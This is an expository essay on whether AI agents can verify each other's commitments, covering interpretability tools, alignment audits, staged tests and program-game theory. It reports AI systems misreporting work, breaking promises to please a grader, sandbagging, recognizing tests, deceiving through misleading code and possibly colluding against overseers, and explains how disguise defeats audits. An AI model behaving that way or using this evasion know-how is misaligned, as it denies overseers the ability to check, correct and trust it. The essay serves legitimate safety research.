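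A network's weights also determine its behavior less completely than a program's text determines the program's. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number, although its weights were the same. An agent's memory of earlier work and the tools it can use may change its behavior just as much, so A has to inspect those too, and they can change every day.

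Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They see no equivalent for AI yet, because no method of reading a network's internals gives evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

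No single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever defect. This follows from a theorem the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which applies to any question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

The proof starts by assuming that a checker could always tell whether a program ever defects. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then defects. If P never defects, the new program defects exactly when P finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

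Inspectors can still check some programs, because the theorem rules out only a method that works on all of them. DUPOC does this when it finds a proof about its opponent. An inspector can also refuse to deal with any program it cannot check. Tennenholtz's copy-matching program is an extreme case, since it trusts only copies of itself.

A neural network is an even easier case in one respect. It does a fixed amount of computation for each word, so it always finishes, and if its inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them. In principle, A could try them all, but this would take too much work. A network with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces could receive 10^500 different messages of 100 pieces each, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that can keep unlimited notes and write and run other programs is closer to the case Rice considered.

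Someone can also understand a program's code without knowing what it will do until it runs. Suppose a short program scrambles a starting number a billion times with a standard cryptographic function, then defects if the result is even. The code is easy to follow, but nobody knows a faster way to learn the program's move than to carry out the billion steps. An agent that decides after long deliberation may be similar. A would then have to run the copy through the deliberation, and could do so only for situations A had thought of.

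### Reading activations

Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent and do, can already answer some narrow questions. Šekrst and Geld recount a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which was a fairly independent test of their interpretation. But analyzing this one question took a great deal of human effort, and it is much harder to say what an intention to break a treaty would look like than what the right answer about Texas would.

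Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a tool that describes a model's activations in readable English with much less human effort. One copy of the model learns to write the description of an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

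The descriptions are partly connected to what the model does next. According to the tool, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activation. About half the time, the model stopped using "rabbit" and changed its rhyme to match the edited description.

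The tool also makes things up, sometimes quoting phrases that were never in the text the model was reading. An inspector can catch those errors by looking at the text, but can't check a statement about the model's plans this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes than to details, favor claims that recur across several words, and look for confirmation from other methods.

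Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection, which is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. An experiment with a small open model, reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, supports this. Researchers began training such a tool with entirely implausible statements. The finished tool rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal version, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true. The rabbit experiment is better evidence because it tested the description against the model's behavior.

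### Reading written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is far easier to read than activations, and it sometimes openly states a plan to deceive. But a model can act on a consideration it never writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 for reasoning about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Such reasoning appeared in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but the model's final action was aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

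Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions forbade macros, a type of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. It never mentioned a grader in its written output, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 likewise never mentioned the reward that changed its answers.

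Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of bad intentions than of good ones. If B wrote down a plan to betray A, that would be alarming, but the absence of such a plan would show little, especially if B knew that A would read the reasoning.

### Tests that the agent recognizes

If A can't interpret what it reads, it can still run the staged tests that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni proposed. These tests are informative only if the copy behaves as it would in a real situation.

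Recent models often seem to distinguish tests from real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs, Claude declined to blackmail him and never said it suspected a test, but the description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model thought it was being tested in 16 percent of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1 percent of real conversations.

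Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signs that the model recognized a test changed as expected when the prompts of 11 tests were rewritten to look more realistic. The rewriting never increased the signs and usually reduced them, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might reflect something else that differs between tests and real use, such as artificial wording. This objection matters less to an inspector than it might seem, because an agent that behaves well whenever the wording looks artificial would also pass the test.

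Running more tests helps only if each one is a separate chance to fool the agent. Suppose a hostile agent recognizes a staged situation 90 percent of the time and betrays its partner whenever it is fooled. If the tests are independent, it has about a 12 percent chance of passing all 20 in a series. But if all 20 share one giveaway that the agent has a 90 percent chance of knowing, it has a 90 percent chance of passing them all. A more cautious agent could behave well unless it was certain that the situation was real. No staged test would catch it, although it would also miss many real opportunities to betray its partner.

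Inspectors can make tests more convincing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code from real uses of a model. A score of how realistic the tests seemed rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly, which suggests that their honesty in that setting did not depend on recognizing tests. But in a negotiation between rivals, A would need B's real instructions and records to build such tests, and B might not want to share them.

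### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In an influential test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of pleasing the reward models that score AI answers. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

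*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched for a model's objective without being told what it was, and three found it. A human team can do this exercise only once, because afterward it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the exercise with a different auditor and their tool for reading activations.

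| Auditor | Access | Found the objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human teams, 2025 | Varied | 3 of 4 teams |
| Single AI auditor, 2025 | Interpretability tools and training data | 13% of runs |
| Many AI auditors pooling their findings, 2025 | The same | 42% of runs |
| AI auditor, 2026 | Other interpretability tools, no training data | Under 3% of runs |
| AI auditor, 2026 | Activation reader, no training data | 12–15% of runs |

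The 2025 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable because the auditors differed, but comparing the 2026 figures with one another is informative. Earlier auditors had succeeded largely by tracing the model's odd habits back to the documents that caused them. A hostile developer would be unlikely to supply those documents, so the last two rows better represent an inspector who has only the weights. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and used the tool to read the activations, and the tool's output described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Sometimes the output also named the fictional Oxford study, although the researchers had not trained the tool on the documents about it. However, a version that read activations from a later stage of the network's computation mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

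A rate of 12 to 15 percent is a real improvement over 3 percent, but auditors still missed the objective they were sent to find in about six of every seven audits.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They hid one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models, then trained the models to deny it. An AI auditor investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. Its average success rate across various tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The rate fell to 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and been explicitly penalized for confessing during training.

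Tools that read the models' internals raised the auditor's success rate on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models that had learned most thoroughly not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. The best tools used another AI to generate many varied prompts, without examining the models' internals, and the most successful raised the overall rate from 35.5 to 58 percent. Results suffered partly because the auditor misused good evidence. When the hidden behavior was cheating on programming tests, for example, one tool pointed to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

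These auditors knew there was something to find, but an inspector also has to avoid accusing honest agents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners that tested auditors on five models. Two secretly performed below their ability on certain tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. After up to 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding something. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The game involved hidden ability rather than hidden aims, and only five models, but it shows how badly a determined developer can confuse an audit.

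All these experiments use behaviors that researchers planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviors that arise on their own. Planted behaviors could be easier or harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves clear traces in a network, which would make planted behaviors easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about its own deception may reveal it in ways that a model trained directly to deceive does not.

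### Changing what a copy believes

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether o3 aimed to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewarded. Both aims produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They didn't describe a disagreement between the developers and the grader in the prompt, because models sometimes recognize that as a test and give the answer they think the evaluator wants.

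Researchers made two copies of each of several saved versions of o3, taken from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

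| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually kept its word if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it otherwise, even though it then believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It might have earned an excellent score on an ordinary test of honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, and less consistently in harmless choices of programming style, over 14 sets of tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their choices in conflicts between other parties changed little.

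To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. It also gave higher readings for two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on tests. For one, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

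Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method could reveal other dispositions. A might teach one copy of B's agent that A has disarmed and another that A can still retaliate, then compare how they treat a ceasefire. B would have to let A retrain its agent, which is far more access than any arms inspector has had. More capable agents may also notice that a belief was planted. If the two copies behave alike, A cannot easily tell whether the agent is trustworthy or did not adopt the belief it was taught. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, so they show that such a disposition can arise and that inspectors can sometimes detect it, but not how common it is.

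### How disguise changes the meaning of a pass

Suppose 20 percent of agents are hostile, and an audit flags 90 percent of hostile agents and 10 percent of benign ones. Of 1,000 agents, 200 are hostile, and 20 of those pass. Of the 800 benign agents, 720 pass. By Bayes' rule, an agent that passes has a 20/740 chance of being hostile, or about 3 percent.

Now suppose hostile agents learn to disguise themselves, while the audit treats benign agents as before.

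| Hostile agents the audit detects | Hostile agents that pass | Benign agents that pass | Chance that a passing agent is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| 50% | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| 20% | 160 | 720 | 18% |
| 10% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

If detection falls to 20 percent, a pass lowers the chance that an agent is hostile only from 20 to 18 percent. At 10 percent, the audit flags hostile and benign agents at the same rate, so a pass doesn't change that chance at all. Disguise also makes accusations less reliable. Without disguise, 180 of the 260 flagged agents (69 percent) are hostile. When detection falls to 20 percent, only 40 of 120 (33 percent) are.

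The difference can decide whether A cooperates. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where betrayal leaves A with −9, A should cooperate only if the chance that its partner is trustworthy is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. Without an audit, the chance is 80 percent, slightly too low. If the audit works well, a pass raises it to 97 percent. If disguise has cut the audit's detection rate to 20 percent, a pass raises it to exactly 9/11, and A gains nothing on average by cooperating.

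The success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured, which range from about 20 to about 50 percent, fall in the middle of this table. They are only a rough guide, because naming a behavior that is known to exist is a different task from deciding whether an agent is hostile. Better tools cannot solve the whole problem, because cryptographers have shown that some planted behaviors can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights.

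### Whether reading could become easier than hiding

Optimists reply that today's auditors are a poor guide to what advanced agents could do. One reader of Leskelä's survey thought a very large neural network might well be able to examine a second one and verify its commitments, perhaps without knowing much about how the second had been trained. This reader thought finding a hidden aim may be easier than hiding one. A hostile agent has to hide its aim in everything it computes, because an inspector needs to find it only once. The activation reader gives this view some support, since it found a hidden motive without the training data that earlier auditors had needed.

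The models that had learned not to confess are evidence against this, because fairly simple training defeated most of the auditor's tools. It is still unclear whether inspectors or hostile developers gain more as AI improves, and experiments in which the two sides have similar capabilities cannot settle the question.

Developers could also design agents to be understandable from the start. Leskelä's survey mentions an argument from interpretability research that many different models can usually perform a task about equally well, so some of them are likely to be understandable. It is unclear whether this is true of agents with very general abilities. Developers could also build an agent from separate parts that an inspector can examine one at a time. Leskelä doubts this would be enough, because an agent could use a trustworthy part for an untrustworthy purpose.

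If readable agents became available, A could learn something from B's choice of agent. By the logic of unraveling, a developer who insisted on an unreadable agent would seem to have something to hide. But as long as unreadable agents perform much better, peaceful developers will also have a good reason to use them, and A will learn little from B's choice.

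## How disguise and partial transparency erode cooperation

An audit of a neural network gives the inspector probabilities, which DUPOC cannot use because it needs its opponent's full text. Duclaux and colleagues therefore extended the theory of program games to partial transparency, where each agent learns something, but not everything, about the other's program.

### Acting on a belief

In their model, both players choose from a known list of programs. A's program receives a belief about B's program instead of its text. The belief gives a probability for each program on the list and depends on which one B submitted. If B submits DUPOC, for example, A's program might receive 50 percent for DUPOC, 30 percent for a program that always cooperates and 20 percent for one that always defects. Under complete transparency, the belief always gives 100 percent to the program B submitted. If the belief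 is the same whatever B submits, A learns nothing and the game is the same as the ordinary one.

The link between programs and beliefs can represent whatever A can find out, such as B's answers to test questions or the fact that both agents come from the same model family.

Each program acts on these probabilities using a caution level between 0 and 1. It adds up the probabilities of the programs on the list that it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and it cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. In the example, a version of DUPOC that follows this rule would cooperate with DUPOC or the program that always cooperates if it were certain of facing either one. Their probabilities add up to 0.8, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 and defects at 0.9.

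Unlike the original DUPOC, this version can be exploited, because it proves facts about programs on a list, and its actual opponent may be one to which it assigned a low probability.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that doesn't affect anything the other side observes. Duclaux and colleagues ask what happens if a player can always make such a change. This requires that for any program player A has submitted, any belief that program receives about B, and any move A would like to make, the list of programs contains another that makes that move and looks the same to B.

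Their theorem states that if both players can do this and neither chooses a program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without inspection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

Suppose A and B have submitted programs that cooperate with each other, so each gets 2. A can replace its program with one that looks the same to B but defects. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument works in any game. If a player's move is not a best reply to the other's move, that player can switch to a look-alike program that makes a better move, and the other program will not react. In equilibrium, each move must therefore be a best reply to the other, so the moves are a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

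Under the theorem, every such equilibrium of the ordinary game also remains available. Each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always makes the equilibrium move. Neither player can gain by switching programs, because the other program will make the same move regardless.

Disguise by one side is enough to destroy cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only A can hide its changes, A defects in every such equilibrium, so B defects too. This ability hurts A, which would get a payoff of 2 instead of 0 if it could convincingly give it up.

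In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game, so it remains one even when disguise is perfect. But inspection then cannot help the players reach it by showing each what the other will do.

Staged tests are a practical example. If B sees only how A's program behaves in a set of test situations, A can change what the program does in every other situation without B noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter betrayal only if the agent cannot tell them from real situations, and recent models often can.

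The theorem requires that a hidden change be available for every program and every belief, which is a demanding condition. It also assumes that disguise does not reduce a player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains only 1 by betraying a cooperator, so building a disguise would not be worthwhile if it reduced the player's payoff by more than 1. For neural networks, the cryptographic results on undetectable planted behaviors suggest that the condition is not far-fetched, but they do not show that every developer could meet it with few resources.

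### Disguises that sometimes fail

Even imperfect detection of hidden changes of plan can sustain cooperation. *Translucent Players* (2016) models people who intend to cooperate but consider defecting. Each believes that, with some probability, another player will notice the change of plan and defect in response.

An earlier version, *Translucent Players* (2014), gives the exact condition for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Cooperation is an equilibrium if d × p × b is at least c for both players, where d is the chance of detection and p is the probability that the other player cooperates.

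With the payoffs used so far, c is 1 and b is 3. If the partner is certain to cooperate, d must be at least one third. At that minimum, a player who switches to defection gets 3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2, the same as from cooperating. If the partner cooperates only 80 percent of the time, d must be at least 42 percent. If cooperation is less valuable, so that b is 1.25, d must be at least 80 percent even with a fully reliable partner.

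So inspectors do not need to catch every disguise, and the number they need to catch depends on the stakes. The success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured, about 22 to 51 percent, fall on both sides of one third, but they are only a rough guide to d. A hostile developer could also test a disguise against the inspectors' own tools and keep improving it until d was low enough.

### How much the simulated programs needed to see

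Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency with the same eight programs they had used to study complete transparency. They kept the payoffs fixed and varied how much information each program received about the other.

The signals were either behavioral or syntactic. Two programs count as behaviorally similar if they make the same moves against most of the eight programs, and as syntactically similar if few edits would turn one's code into the other's. In both cases, the belief gives the most weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent, and a setting controls how sharply the belief concentrates on them.

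A transparency number puts the two kinds of signal on one scale. One of the eight programs is chosen at random as the opponent, and a program is then drawn at random from the belief that this opponent produces. The transparency number is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the draw removes on average. It ranges from 0, where the draw reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. At 0.48, the draw leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs, and at 0.14 about as much as a choice among six.

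For each caution level, the table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, to the nearest hundredth.

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. At caution 0.8 with behavioral signals, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population reaches it. The jump comes from the caution rule, under which a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80 percent probability to its opponent being acceptable.

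At caution 1, a program defects if there is even a tiny chance that its opponent is unacceptable. Only complete transparency rules out that chance, so cooperation requires it.

Below the thresholds, nearly all populations end in mutual defection. With behavioral signals, there are three narrow ranges in which populations never settle and mutual cooperation happens about 20 percent of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so greater transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

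### Why the thresholds do not carry over to real agents

A transparency of 0.48 is meaningful only relative to eight equally likely programs. Nobody can list all the neural networks a rival might deploy, let alone say how likely each one is.

The number also counts all information equally, although some of it is useless for deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose eight programs form four pairs, and the two programs in each pair always make opposite moves. A signal that reveals the pair but not the program removes two thirds of the uncertainty. Yet each player can reverse its move without changing the signal, so by the theorem inspection adds nothing. Now suppose four of the eight programs cooperate only with one another, and a signal reveals just whether a program is one of those four. This signal removes only one third of the uncertainty but can sustain full cooperation, because a player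 who leaves the group meets defection. In the table, syntactic signals need less transparency than behavioral ones up to caution 0.7 and more at 0.8 and 0.9, so the amount of information cannot be all that matters.

None of the eight programs was designed to produce misleading signals, so the simulations show the effects of partial transparency, which is an easier problem than deliberate disguise. A developer who knew how a rival measured similarity could write a program that resembled DUPOC but defected, and a threshold calculated without that program would be too low.

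Even the single threshold at each caution level depends on an assumption. To determine what DUPOC does against two of the simulating programs, Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears before returning, so a little more openness can sometimes remove it.

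Agents that can see enough of each other to build trust may also cooperate against third parties, including their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may need to limit transparency between agents.

### Language models as readers of code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, measures how well language models can read short programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the predictions by running the programs.

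The researchers removed all comments from the code. In one version they also replaced the names of the strategies, and in another they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

| Model | Original names | All names replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 65.6% |

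The best models classified the programs almost as well without the strategies' names, so they were following the code's logic and not just recognizing famous strategies. Programs that made some moves at random were harder to classify.

Replacing names is only a mild disguise, because it leaves every step of the program in place for a patient reader to trace. A hostile author would also change the logic, for instance by making betrayal depend on a calculation that is hard to follow. The test would not count a program as uncooperative if it betrayed its partner in round 11.

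An accuracy of 84 percent may also be too low when the stakes are high. Suppose half of all programs are cooperative and a model makes mistakes equally often on both kinds. A verdict of "cooperative" is then right 84 percent of the time, just above the 82 percent that A needs if betrayal would leave it with −9.

The strongest models in this test date from 2025, and today's models probably read such programs much better. They are probably also better at writing programs that mislead a reader, so higher scores on the same 239 strategies would not show that inspectors had improved more than the agents trying to mislead them.

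### Agents told to deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs for each other to read. All the agents used the model Kimi K2, with one of three instructions. Some had only to maximize their score, while others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone. The third group, the deceptive agents, could mislead their opponents wherever it helped, including through the way they presented their code. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches the agents could study their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own.

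Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the programs. In its assessment, the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to make much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. They took some points from the cooperative agents but did not do substantially better than their opponents overall. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against what they had seen in the previous match.

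The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterward. The agents increasingly relied on what had happened in earlier matches, so some of the cooperation came from repeated play rather than inspection.

The researchers then calculated which kind of agent would spread if higher scores meant more copies. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 whenever the opponent takes a coin of that color. In this game, the plain score-maximizers eliminated both other kinds of agent from any starting mix.

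Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation may survive in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because simple strategies such as tit for tat work well and are easy to write. A fair rule for sharing coins on a grid is harder to code. If so, cooperation through readable programs may be most fragile in complicated disputes, where rivals would need it most. But the experiment covers only two games and one model, and assumes that each agent sees the program its opponent actually used.

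### Strategies in plain language

An agent will often have a summary of an investigation into a rival instead of the rival's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies this case with strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and can split it equally with the other player or keep it all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

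Each of nine strategies played the dictator against all nine, including itself. Money has diminishing returns in this game, so receiving half the endowment is worth about five times what the dictator gives up by sharing it. The winning strategy shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. This result depends on the diminishing returns. When Glass made an equal split worth less than half as much to each player as the whole endowment, always taking won.

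Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. Two other models made the same decision in 97.5 and 96.3 percent of cases, so the texts were clear enough for different models to interpret in nearly the same way.

Clear texts did not prevent every conflict. One strategy refuses to share with anyone who is generous to takers. Another protects the generous by refusing to share with anyone who would take from them. Both strategies reward cooperators and punish takers, and players using them can read each other's rules in full. These players still punish each other because their rules differ on how to treat a third player who is generous to takers.

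When two players each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. The texts don't determine which one occurs, so the outcome also depends on the language model that reads them. Claude chose sharing, partly because it read the strategy as cooperative. A more suspicious reader could interpret the same texts correctly and choose taking.

Glass assumes that the strategy descriptions are accurate and acknowledges that misrepresentation would change the game. In this tournament, a player cannot describe one strategy and follow another, because the language model carries out the description. Outside the tournament, a rival could describe a generous strategy to inspectors and run a different one.

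Reading an opponent's code seems to be difficult even when the code is genuine. In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Glass, attempts to analyze opponents failed so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

### When all an agent sees is a similarity score

An agent may learn even less about its opponent than a summary would tell it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies programs that receive a single number measuring how much they differ from each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tests how language models respond to such a number.

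If two agents almost always make the same choice, an agent that decides to cooperate can expect the other to cooperate too. This is a controversial reason to cooperate, because one agent's decision does not cause the other's. For agents that accept this reasoning, cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used if the similarity is above 50 percent.

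Nine models played that game once, with a stated similarity between 0 and 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

A false score induced cooperation almost as well as a real one. The researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an agent will behave. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized it as noise, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 percent. Anyone who could forge the score could therefore get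 some of these agents to cooperate and then betray them, without imitating a cooperative program.

The models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that a similarity score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the scores were much higher, and the models achieved about 62 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. They benefited from overestimating similarity because their partners did the same, but an agent facing a hostile partner would not.

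Kundu and colleagues expect that future models may examine such scores more critically. Until then, they advise against using scores that nobody can verify.

### Agents that keep learning

Most agents in these studies stay fixed while they play, but Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, examined agents that adjust their behavior after every round. Each agent could predict how the other would respond to it, as in Oesterheld's simulation-based program, and had to act independently at least one time in a thousand to stop the chain of predictions. Only the simplest learners failed to reach cooperation, although *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* summarizes the result as a failure without that qualification.

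Those learners treated the opponent as a fixed part of the world and moved toward whatever would have earned more against it. They always ended in mutual defection. Even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's cooperative program, cooperation began to break down after a few hundred rounds. An agent does slightly better by cooperating without checking when its partner almost always returns cooperation, but once it stops checking, the partner can gain by defecting.

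Other learners took into account that their opponent was also learning and that their own behavior would shape what it learned. They reliably learned to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation was worth 30 to each player and mutual defection 10, and after 1,000 rounds of learning they averaged about 29. An agent that looked further ahead than its opponent gained no advantage, so developers would have little reason to compete to build agents with more foresight for this game.

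Chicken was much harder. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 30. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If both go straight, each gets −30. The simplest learners avoided a crash because one learned to swerve and the other to go straight. The more sophisticated learners tried to push each other into swerving, often by committing to go straight. In some versions, they gave a lot of weight to a rough approximation of the opponent's learning. Each then expected the other to swerve, and both went straight.
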